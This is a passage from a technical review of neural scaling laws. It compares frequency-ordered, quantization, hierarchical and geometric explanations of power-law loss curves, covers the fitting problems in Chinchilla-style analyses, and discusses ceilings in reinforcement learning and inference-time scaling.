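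A larger system in this model has learned every pattern a smaller one has, so the systems are nested and the theorem applies. Each newly learned pattern is no more common than the one before it, so the gain per pattern never rises. The tail mass in this model is easy to calculate, unlike the tail mass in Majumdar's bound for prediction tasks.

### The rate for a power-law tail

Zou and colleagues assume that the frequency of the kth pattern is

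p_k = k^−α / Z,

where α is greater than 1 and Z makes the frequencies add up to 1. (Neither α here nor γ below has the same meaning as in the fitted scaling laws.) This is a Zipf distribution, named after the linguist George Zipf, who found a similar rule for words. Replacing the sum beyond k with an integral gives

tail ≈ k^−(α−1) / ((α−1)·Z).

If α = 1.5, the tail is proportional to 1/√k. Doubling the number of learned patterns then removes 29% of the tail, whether the system started with a hundred patterns or a million, and halving the tail takes four times as many patterns. The per-doubling claim is therefore true in this model and the fractional claim is false, as on the measured loss curve.

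Zou and colleagues assume that a model with N parameters can learn a number of patterns proportional to N^γ, where γ is at most 1. The reducible loss is then proportional to N^(−γ(α−1)). If γ = 1, every pattern takes the same number of parameters, and with α = 1.5, halving the reducible loss takes four times as many parameters.

Data limits learning in a different way, because a system cannot learn a pattern that never appears in its training examples. The kth pattern appears about D·p_k times in D examples. If a system learns a pattern after seeing it once, the number of patterns it learns, k, grows as D^(1/α), and the loss is proportional to D^(−(α−1)/α). For α = 1.5, halving the loss requires learning four times as many patterns, which takes 4^1.5 = 8 times as much data. If a system must see each pattern 100 times to learn it, it needs 100 times as much data to reach any given k, but halving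 the loss still takes 8 times as much data.

Since training compute is proportional to parameters times data, halving the loss takes 4 × 8 = 32 times the compute. With γ = 1, the model also predicts that a parameter exponent of a implies a data exponent of a/(1+a), so researchers can test the model without knowing α.

### What the derivation assumes

The patterns have to be independent, so that learning one neither helps nor hinders learning another and their losses add up. The system has to learn common patterns before rare ones. The number of patterns it can learn has to grow as N^γ, and their frequencies have to follow the power law.

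The general result also requires errors on learned patterns to shrink at least as fast as the tail, a condition Zou and colleagues omit. They allow a small error δ to remain on each learned pattern, but drop δ from the upper bound on the loss. If a system kept a 1% error on everything it had learned, its loss would never fall below about 1%, however many patterns it knew.

The data rate does not depend on this step, because we can calculate it directly. Pattern k is missing from D examples with probability (1−p_k)^D, and summing p_k·(1−p_k)^D over all patterns gives the same exponent. This calculation also shows that the boundary between learned and unlearned patterns is less sharp than the definition requires. For α = 1.5, a pattern with a 90% chance of being missing is about eight times further down the list than one with a 10% chance, at any dataset size.

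Zou and colleagues tested the predictions by training small networks to reproduce their input, which was one of 1,000 symbols. The symbols' frequencies followed Zipf distributions with different values of α.

| α | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

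The agreement is close, but the experiment made the symbols independent, so it cannot show whether patterns in language are independent too. The result for model size, N, was further from the ideal case, in which the number of learned symbols grows as N^γ with γ = 1. At α = 1.5, the measured γ was 0.53, so halving the loss takes about 14 times as many parameters instead of four times as many.

Zou and colleagues also derive a rate for the number of training steps. A common pattern appears more often during training, and the network may learn more from each appearance. They combine the two effects in an exponent β, which is 1 if only the first effect exists. They find that the loss falls as the number of steps to the power −(α−1)/(αβ). Their analysis of a simplified network suggests that β is about 2, in which case halving the loss at α = 1.5 takes 64 times as many steps. They describe β as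 an invariant property of the training method, but their estimates range from 1.65 at α = 1.3 to 2.49 at α = 2.1.

One proposal is to speed up learning by removing rare material from the training data, which raises α. At α = 2, halving the loss takes four times the data instead of eight. However, this improvement applies only to the pruned data. If users still ask about the deleted patterns, the system will fail on them, and its loss on the pruned data will not include those failures.

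### Lighter and heavier tails

The tail doesn't have to follow a power law. In the table below, one tail halves with each new pattern, another is the square-root tail from the example, and the last is so heavy that the number of patterns must be squared to halve it. The formulas apply from k = 4 onwards.

| Patterns learned (k) | Tail 1/2^k | Tail 1/√k | Tail 1/log₂k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
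| 16 | 0.000015 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 256 | about 10^−77 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 65,536 | effectively 0 | 0.0039 | 0.063 |

All three tails satisfy the theorem, but a developer would see very different gains from each doubling. With the halving tail, doubling from four patterns to eight removes 94% of the remainder, and later doublings remove even more. With the square-root tail, every doubling removes 29%. With the logarithmic tail, the share falls from 33% for a doubling that starts at 4 patterns to 11% at 256 and 6% at 65,536. The fractional claim is therefore true only for the logarithmic tail.

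The square-root and logarithmic tails are equal at both 4 and 16 patterns, so a short record of progress may not distinguish them.

The contrast is less extreme when we count training examples instead of patterns. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analysed a learner that only memorises labelled examples. It answers correctly when an item comes up again and makes an error on anything new. Its expected error after n examples is the sum of p_k·(1−p_k)^n, the same formula that gives the data rate above.

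Hutter found that when each pattern in the tail is half as common as the last, the error falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Finding each further pattern takes about twice as many examples, so halving the error takes twice the data. For the logarithmic tail, halving the error requires roughly squaring the number of examples.

The error falls much faster if the list of items is finite and all are equally common. With m items and n examples, it falls as e^(−n/m). For 1,000 items, the error is 37% after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 5,000. In Hutter's model, slow power-law progress depends on a supply of ever rarer items to learn.

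Hutter also applied the memorising learner to the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the different words appeared only once. The error roughly followed a power law at first, but eventually fell faster because the learner was running out of new words. A real tail could likewise follow a power law over the whole range developers have explored and still come to an end. Near that end, each doubling would remove a larger share of the remaining error.

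Hutter calls the memorising learner "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", although he believes it captures a true reason for scaling laws in data. Its main defect is that it cannot generalise. It can answer only the sums in its training data, while a neural network that has learned to add can also answer new ones.

### Smooth curves from many small jumps

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model learns indivisible skills, which they call quanta, rather than memorised items. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out a procedure, such as continuing a numbered list, so it can work on inputs the model has never seen.

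Their hypothesis has three parts. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends on which ones it has. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first. The frequencies with which the quanta help prediction follow a power law. If each quantum also needs the same number of parameters and the same minimum number of training examples, the rates are those derived above with γ = 1. *Effective Frontiers* allows other values of γ and treats training steps more generally, where Michaud and colleagues in effect assumed β = 1.

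The hypothesis offers an explanation for why average loss falls smoothly with scale even though some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a particular size. It holds that a network learns each pattern, or quantum, suddenly, but that each accounts for only a small part of the remaining loss. Under the power law, after a network has learned k patterns, the next removes about (α−1)/k of the remaining loss. For α = 1.5, that is 0.5% after 100 patterns and 0.05% after 1,000, so the steps soon become too small to see on a graph of average loss.

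Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. Each input contained a string of 100 zeros and ones and a code that identified the puzzle. The network had to report whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even, with a different set of three for each puzzle. The frequency of the kth puzzle was proportional to k^−1.4, so the predicted exponents were 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data.

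The average loss fell along a smooth curve, roughly as predicted. But on individual puzzles, the networks usually made little progress below a threshold of data or parameters, and solved the puzzle above it. They learned the puzzles roughly in order from most to least common. The results for model size were noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting parameters influenced which puzzles it learned.

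The pattern is less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across sizes of the Pythia models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size. On most tokens, it improved at several sizes, which fits the hypothesis only if predicting one token often relies on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that learning might instead be fundamentally gradual. They had only one training run for each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

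To look for quanta, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. For each token, the paper calculated how the loss would respond to a small change in every parameter. If two tokens had similar patterns, the model probably used the same mechanism for both, so an algorithm grouped them together. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers.

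If groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should follow the power law. The size of the kth largest group fell roughly as k^−1.24, while the Pythia models' parameter exponent of 0.083 implied k^−1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the measured −1.24 at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible.

But the range is too wide for this to be much of a test. With γ = 1, halving the reducible loss would take about five times the parameters at a power of −1.44, and over 30 million times at −1.04. The expected power was also too small in magnitude, because it came from a fit without a floor under the loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the same six models with a floor and found an exponent almost twice as large. That moves the expected power to about −1.16, closer to the measured one, but the measurement is just as uncertain.

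### Power laws from data without a power law

Hutter shows that a power law in the frequencies can produce a power law in the loss, as do Michaud and colleagues. This does not by itself show the reverse, that the measured scaling laws imply a power law in the skills in language. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws need such a cause.

The training text for small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, came from random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Every pair of points had the same chance of being linked, and each step of a walk went to one of the linked points with equal probability. Most points had close to the average of about 13 links, so neither the points nor the moves between them followed a power law in frequency.

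The loss nevertheless fell as a power law above a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted exponential curves, but the average squared error of the power-law fits was about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data.

The walker's next move is random, so these networks had to learn probabilities, and one example is not enough to estimate a probability. If they had learned each move from a single example, as Hutter's memoriser learns an item, equal frequencies would have produced a nearly exponential curve. Counting how often each move occurred would give estimates whose squared errors shrink in proportion to 1/D, so the excess loss would also fall as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. This power law doesn't depend on some patterns being rarer than others, because all the estimates start out rough and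 improve together.

Counting does not fully explain the result either, because the transformers' data exponent was 0.75 instead of 1. The quantization model's rule linking the two exponents would give 0.51.

In another network, a few points had very many links and most had few, so the frequencies in the data did follow a power law. The scaling curves were still similar, though a power law fitted the results for model size slightly less well. Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on artificial texts of increasing complexity and found that the structure of the sequences had a clearer effect.

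| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text that imitates only the pairs of adjacent tokens in English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The parameter exponent halved as the text came to resemble English, while the data exponent changed little after the first step.

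A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence that task frequencies follow a power law. The quantization model may still be right about language, but supporting it requires more specific evidence, such as a measured list of skills and their frequencies.

### Explanations from geometry

Other models derive power laws from the shape of the data. Hutter reviews a simple version, in which a system approximates an unknown function of d variables by dividing the input space into a grid and storing one value per cell. Halving the cell width halves the error but requires 2^d times as many cells, so the error falls as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of parameters. With ten variables, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many parameters. If the function is smoother, a better method can achieve N^(−2/d), and halving the error takes only 32 times as many.

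In practice, d is the number of independent ways in which the data vary, which may be much smaller than the number of input values. The theory predicts that the exponent depends on d and on how smooth the function is, even if every region of the input space is equally common. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the theory can explain their results, because sequences of separate tokens have no obvious geometric surface.

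*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines the geometric explanation with quanta. It uses percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how randomly connected points join into clusters. Depending on how densely the points connect, a dataset is either mostly one large surface with few dimensions, where the geometric explanation applies, or many separate clusters that act as quanta and whose sizes follow a power law.

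Loss may also come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If this interference caused most of the loss, doubling the network's width would halve the loss, largely regardless of how common the features were. With a fixed number of layers, parameters grow roughly as the square of the width, so halving the loss would take four times the parameters. The example with α = 1.5 and γ = 1 gives the same figure, but for a different reason.

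### Skills that require other skills

Michaud and colleagues list the assumption that quanta are independent as a limitation of their model, and suggest that quanta may form a hierarchy in which some depend on others. Learning a rare pattern can then add far more coverage than the pattern's own frequency, because it allows a system to learn more common ones. Suppose that α = 1.5 and that no system can learn the 10th most common pattern until it has learned the 1,000th. Pattern 10 makes up 1.2% of cases and pattern 1,000 only 0.0012%. Learning both therefore adds about 1,000 times as much coverage as learning pattern 1,000 alone.

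Gains can also rise when a task needs several skills at once. In the next table, the patterns have the same frequencies as before and the system learns them in order, but some tasks need one pattern while others need ten, drawn independently. If the system has learned a share s of the patterns, weighted by frequency, it solves a share s of the one-pattern tasks and s^10 of the ten-pattern tasks.

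| Patterns learned | One-pattern tasks solved | Gain (points) | Ten-pattern tasks solved | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.4% | – | 1.9% | – |
| 10 | 76.4% | 9.0 | 6.8% | 4.8 |
| 20 | 83.1% | 6.7 | 15.7% | 8.9 |
| 40 | 88.0% | 4.9 | 27.8% | 12.1 |
| 80 | 91.5% | 3.5 | 41.0% | 13.2 |
| 160 | 94.0% | 2.5 | 53.6% | 12.6 |

On one-pattern tasks, each doubling adds less than the one before. On ten-pattern tasks, the gains from the same doublings grow until the system knows 80 patterns, but they must eventually shrink too. Once the tail is small, the failure rate on ten-pattern tasks is about ten times the rate on one-pattern tasks, so both rates fall with the same exponent.

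Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied a fuller version of this problem in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. They generated artificial sentences from a grammar with L levels. Each sentence starts from a label, such as the topic of a text. A rule replaces the label with s symbols, other rules replace each of those symbols with s more, and so on through the last level. Each level has v different symbols, and each symbol has m possible replacements.

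In one task, a network sees the finished sentence and has to identify the label. If all the rules are equally common, it needs about v·m^L examples. With v = m = 25, that is about 16,000 examples for two levels and 390,000 for three. The learning curve is S-shaped because the network learns very little until it approaches that number, then improves quickly once it can tell which groups of symbols stand for the same thing at the level above. Knowing those groups makes the next level easier to work out, and soon the network can reconstruct the whole hierarchy.

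Cagnetta and colleagues then made some rules on the lowest level more common than others, following a power law. Instead of tracing an S-shape, the error now fell as a power law after a long wait, with the same exponent as Hutter's memoriser, (α−1)/α. In this task, the rule frequencies determine how fast the error eventually falls, and the hierarchy determines how long the wait is. Experiments with image-recognition networks trained on these sentences closely matched the predicted curves.

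When the network instead has to predict the last symbol of a sentence from the earlier ones, which is closer to what language models do, it learns the hierarchy one level at a time. Each further level takes m² times as much data as the previous one. According to the theory, learning each level also multiplies the remaining loss by m/v^(s−1). (The published formula for the exponent has this ratio upside down, which would make the loss rise with more data.) For example, with v = 50, m = 25 and s = 2, each level halves the loss and takes 625 times as much data as the previous one.

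This produces a power law even if all the rules are equally common. Making some rules more common than others changes the details of the curve but not its overall slope. If language works this way, measuring how often a model uses each skill would not be enough to predict how quickly its loss falls. Cagnetta and colleagues regard the hierarchical structure of language as a leading candidate for explaining its scaling laws. But they varied rule frequencies at only one level at a time, and every sentence in their grammar has the same length and branching structure, whereas real sentences vary in both.

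## Measured scaling laws against the predicted rates

In the frequency-ordered model, a system learns common patterns before rare ones, and the patterns' frequencies determine how fast its loss falls. Zou and colleagues confirmed the predicted rates on artificial symbols whose frequencies they had chosen. Nobody knows the frequencies of the patterns in language, so a test on language has to start from measured scaling exponents, which depend on how researchers fitted their curves.

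### How researchers fit a scaling law

To fit a scaling law, researchers train a series of models that differ in size, amount of data or both, and record the final loss of each. They then choose a formula and search for the constants that bring it closest to the recorded losses. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with five constants (E, A, B, α and β) to training runs that used between 5 and 500 billion tokens.

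Because no equation gives the best constants directly, a program starts from a guess and adjusts them until the fit stops improving. It may stop at a combination that is better only than similar ones, so Hoffmann and colleagues started from each guess in a grid of 4,500 and kept the best result. To limit the influence of unusual training runs, they measured error with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size.

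The search can still fail. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 240 of Hoffmann's runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and repeated the fit. They found that the original program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. Their refit raised the data exponent from 0.285 to 0.366. For a model of Chinchilla's scale, Hoffmann's constants imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio Chinchilla actually used.

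Even with a better search, a low floor with a slow decline can look like a high floor with a fast one. In the table, the first curve has a floor of 1.70 and a reducible loss of C^−0.155. The second has a floor of 1.49 and a reducible loss of 1.2·C^−0.115.

| Compute | Loss with floor 1.70 | Loss with floor 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.04 | 2.03 |
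| 1,000,000 | 1.82 | 1.74 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.74 | 1.60 |

Over the first thousandfold increase in compute, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.012 in loss. Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from the chart only to within about 0.01, though using many runs together can average out some of this error. Despite the small gap between the curves, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute on the first and over 400 times on the second.

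Leaving out the floor has an even larger effect. If a power law with no floor is drawn through the first curve at 1 and 1,000 units of compute, its exponent is only 0.04, instead of 0.155. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting the floor can easily reduce the exponent to less than half its correct value. They also recommend against using Hoffmann's formula to fit loss jointly to model size and data, because a small neural network fit the losses significantly better.

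### A test with pairs of exponents

If every pattern takes the same number of parameters to learn (γ = 1 in the frequency-ordered model), a parameter exponent of a implies a data exponent of a/(a+1), as Michaud and colleagues also derived. The data exponent must then be smaller than the parameter exponent. The last column of the table gives the value of γ that would fit each measured pair of exponents.

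| Fit | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent | γ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.72 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 | 0.85 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 | 0.60 |

Hoffmann's pair of exponents comes closest to the prediction, but it came from the search that stopped too early. In the refit, the data exponent is 0.108 above the prediction, more than five times its standard error of 0.02. Kaplan's pair also fails, though it is a poor test because the fits had no floor, which probably lowered both exponents. The pair would still fail if both true values were twice as large, because a parameter exponent of 0.152 implies a data exponent of 0.132, not 0.190.

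A smaller γ can make the model fit all three pairs. If d is the data exponent, the model requires γ = a(1−d)/d. For the refit, this gives γ = 0.60, so doubling the parameters lets a system learn about 52% more patterns instead of 100% more. This value is plausible because Zou and colleagues measured 0.53 in their small networks for a tail of similar weight.

But the repaired model has two adjustable numbers, α and γ, to match two measured exponents, so a match alone does not test it. The model still rules out data exponents below a/(a+1), because γ cannot exceed 1. None of the three pairs falls in that range, but this is only weak support. A stronger test would need a separate measurement of γ for language.

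Michaud and colleagues compared their rule with exponents from several earlier studies and concluded that the results were too messy to support or contradict it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. This model predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps, and the paper suggests that equality agrees better with published results. The two exponents in the refit differ by only 0.018, which is within the error.

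Hoffmann's models generally saw each piece of text only once, so more data also meant more training steps. The measured data exponent may therefore reflect how long the models trained rather than how many examples of each pattern they saw. Michaud and colleagues predict the same exponent in either case, but Zou and colleagues do not.

### An exponent derived from the text itself

The pair test uses one fitted exponent to predict the other. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the data exponent from two properties of the text.

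The first property is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−c. Random fluctuations in the correlations measured in a training set of D tokens are proportional to 1/√D. A model can learn from a token n places back only if the correlation is larger than these fluctuations, so the greatest useful distance grows as D^(1/(2c)).

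The second property is how much a longer context helps. Suppose that the uncertainty about the next token, once we know the previous n tokens, approaches its floor as n^−h. If the model makes good use of everything within the useful distance, its reducible loss falls as

D^(−h/(2c)).

The formula has no constants to fit to the loss curve. Cagnetta and colleagues measured c and h in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

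| Text | c | h | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on varying amounts of text. The loss fell at about the predicted rate. On WikiText, the 95% confidence interval for the measured exponent overlapped the prediction when the fit used all eight dataset sizes. On TinyStories, it overlapped for fits using up to 10 of the first 12 dataset sizes. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths will coincide once each is rescaled using c and h, and they nearly did.

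The prediction depends partly on language models. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated h from the losses of trained models because counting how often each long context occurs would take far too much text. They got consistent values from several types of model, which suggests that h is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that the model learns quickly within the useful distance. Their measurements supported this assumption for transformers, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks.

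The models and datasets were small, and the useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Leading systems train on trillions of tokens and can process contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, the rate at which correlations fall changes at a distance of around 32 tokens. If the formula still holds beyond that distance, the data exponent should change once a model has enough data to use those longer distances, so a rate measured on small datasets may not hold for larger ones.

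In this theory, more data helps because it reveals relations across longer distances in the text, even if no skill is rarer than another. A good match on these two texts therefore does not support the frequency-ordered model.

### Exponents that may not depend on the text

The predicted data exponents of 0.141 and 0.185 are much smaller than those fitted to Hoffmann's runs, which are 0.285 in the original fit and 0.366 in the refit. Halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times the data at an exponent of 0.185, 11 times at 0.285, and about 7 times at 0.366.

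Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, suggest that the two sets of numbers may describe different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its predictions over many possible tokens, and the exponent depends on the text. Later, the model often gives one token nearly all the probability. The softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, then provides a weakening signal for further change. In their analysis, this makes the loss fall in proportion to training time to the power −1/3, whatever the text. If they are right, each doubling of data removes a larger fraction of the remainder in the later stage than in the earlier one.

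Liu and Gore argue that the exponents for model size are fixed too. Interference from superposition causes one part of the loss, which is inversely proportional to the network's width. Another part is inversely proportional to the number of layers, because errors average out across layers. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so both parts fall as N^(−1/3). If compute, C, is split optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the compute.

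The refit's exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 are both close to 1/3. Liu and Gore also tested their formula on the Pythia models. When they fitted the exponent for training time freely, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for the four models they checked. The evidence on width and depth is weaker because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes. Most of the other fits fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients. A good fit then shows that the proposed exponents are possible, but other exponents might fit equally well. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs further verification.

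If the exponents are fixed, better data and designs can still help a great deal by lowering the coefficient of the power law. Halving the coefficient of C^−1/6 has the same effect as using 64 times the compute. But each doubling of compute would still reduce the power-law term by only about 11%.

### Training repeatedly on limited text

Liu and Gore also suggest that, once a dataset is large and varied enough, developers could lower the loss further by training on it again. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied repeated training on much smaller datasets. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters for several passes over 100 to 400 million unique tokens. For each of the 20 combinations of model size and data, they tuned the number of passes and the training settings.

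Hoffmann's formula fits these results poorly. It has separate penalties for finite data and finite model size, so extra text should lower the loss by the same amount for every model. In the experiments, extra text helped large models more than small ones, perhaps because small models already lack the capacity to use the text they have.

Xu and colleagues therefore propose a formula based on the quantization model:

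L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

U is the number of different tokens, and ρ controls how sharply the limit on learning switches from model size to data. With unlimited data, the reducible loss falls as N^−α, and with an unlimited model, it falls as U^(−α/(1+α)). These are the exponents of the pair test with γ = 1. When ρ = 1, the formula reduces to one that follows directly from the quantization model. The table gives root-mean-square prediction errors. For the second column, Xu and colleagues fitted the formulas without the 400-million-token runs, then used them to predict those runs.

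| Formula | All 20 results | 400-million-token runs | Another team's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quantization, ρ = 1 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Quantization, free ρ | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The results clearly favour a formula in which the benefit of data depends on model size. They are weaker evidence for the quantization model itself, because no rival formula had both a free ρ and two independent exponents.

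The fitted limits also show how hard it is to estimate the loss floor. For an infinitely large model, the formula gives a data exponent of 0.125 and a floor of 0.306, compared with Hoffmann's floor of 1.69. The floors need not be equal because the texts differ, but the fit rests on only a fourfold range of data. At an exponent of 0.125, quadrupling the data removes only 16% of the reducible loss, so the floor is almost entirely extrapolated.

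Xu and colleagues also added a second training objective, predicting the next token with some earlier tokens hidden. At 200 to 400 million tokens, this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text, although it required more computation. On their fitted curve for infinitely large models, 1.3 times as much text lowers the reducible loss by only about 3%.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

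Scores on problems with checkable answers behave differently from loss, because they have a maximum of 1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how such scores rise during reinforcement learning. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one processor. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. The scores followed an S-shaped curve,

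R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the score is halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how steep the curve is. In the main comparisons, B was about 2 for their preferred method. The next table shows the curve for B = 2.

| Compute | Share of total gain | Added by this doubling | Share of remaining gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
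| M/4 | 6% | – | – |
| M/2 | 20% | 14 points | 15% |
| M | 50% | 30 points | 38% |
| 2M | 80% | 30 points | 60% |
| 4M | 94% | 14 points | 71% |
| 8M | 98% | 4 points | 74% |

Majumdar's theorem allows this shape, in which the gains per doubling first grow and then shrink. The fractional claim is false throughout, because each doubling closes a larger share of the remaining gap to the ceiling than the previous doubling did. Far beyond M, the curve becomes a power law and the share levels off at 75%.

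Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, meaning the model would fail on about a third of the problems. A power law fitted to almost the same part of the run instead put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the power-law fit slightly later lowered its ceiling to 0.74. The run actually levelled off near 0.65.

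The ceilings changed with the method. In one early experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 0.02, so the improvement was real. Larger batches of problems, longer answers and some changes to the training objective also raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

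Other changes, such as to how the method averages errors, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The effects also depended on the rest of the method. Once Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices, undoing the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still worsened the larger one.

Each ceiling therefore applies to a particular combination of model, training data and method. When a run levels off, more of the same training will add little, but a different method may still add a lot. Longer training may also stop improving scores on outside tests while scores on the held-back problems are still rising, as happened in runs with small batches.

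*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most training runs end well before the plateau appears. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed number of points per doubling of compute. On average, both explained more than 99% of the variation in the fitted range. Both predicted mathematics scores reliably up to twice the fitted compute, but were less reliable for coding and planning. When a run ends well before the plateau, the data do not show whether the gains per doubling have begun to shrink. The simpler law must eventually fail, though, because it would push the score above 1.

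### More computation per answer

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) represents reasoning as a partly random search through a network of skills. It derives from this that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a pattern others had already observed. The paper includes no new measurements of scaling curves, so it explains the pattern but does not show how widely it holds.

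Repeated attempts can make the share of problems solved rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Suppose a system can check answers perfectly and keeps trying until it succeeds. It will probably solve a problem with a one-in-a-thousand success rate within a few thousand attempts. If success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from certainty to one in a million, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 17 percentage points to the share solved. The gains stay constant over most of that millionfold range, then disappear when almost no unsolved problems remain.

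Here too, a change of method can raise performance above a plateau. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning has improved performance on tasks where increasing model size alone had stopped helping, and their theory reproduces this.

### Predictions beyond the tested range

Within the tested range, the fits for loss agree fairly well. Hoffmann's constants, the refit and Liu and Gore's fixed exponents imply that each doubling of well-allocated compute removes 10%, 12% and 11% of the reducible loss, respectively. These estimates are not independent, because all three use Hoffmann's runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that the recommended split of compute between parameters and data still held.

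Predictions for larger models are less certain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that, like the one from Xu and colleagues, makes the benefit of data depend on model size. On the Farseer models, a large public set of training runs, its error was about a third of that of Hoffmann's formula when predicting larger models, and less than half when predicting longer training. But the two formulas did about equally well on the most distant predictions when fitted to the full range of smaller runs.

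Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested this uncertainty most directly in *Ambiguous Fits*. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to four published sets of training runs, including those for Meta's Llama 3, using the standard search, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

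Part of that disagreement comes from the standard search, whose fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore developed a method that divides the possible constants into regions and discards a region only after proving that it contains no good fit. On artificial data, even fits within 1% of the lowest possible error could give estimates of the required compute that differed by a factor of 75. Runs at larger scales could remove this uncertainty, but a more thorough search would not.

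None of these studies includes the leading models of 2026, whose developers rarely publish their losses, so outsiders cannot check whether the largest training runs still follow the earlier curves. A new run on those curves would extend the range over which the rate is known, but it would not show that a limit exists. In Hoffmann's formula, the loss approaches a floor whatever values its constants take, and in Khatri's, the score approaches a ceiling. Both formulas assume that gains eventually shrink toward zero, so a good fit to either is not evidence that they will.

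## From lower loss to solved tasks

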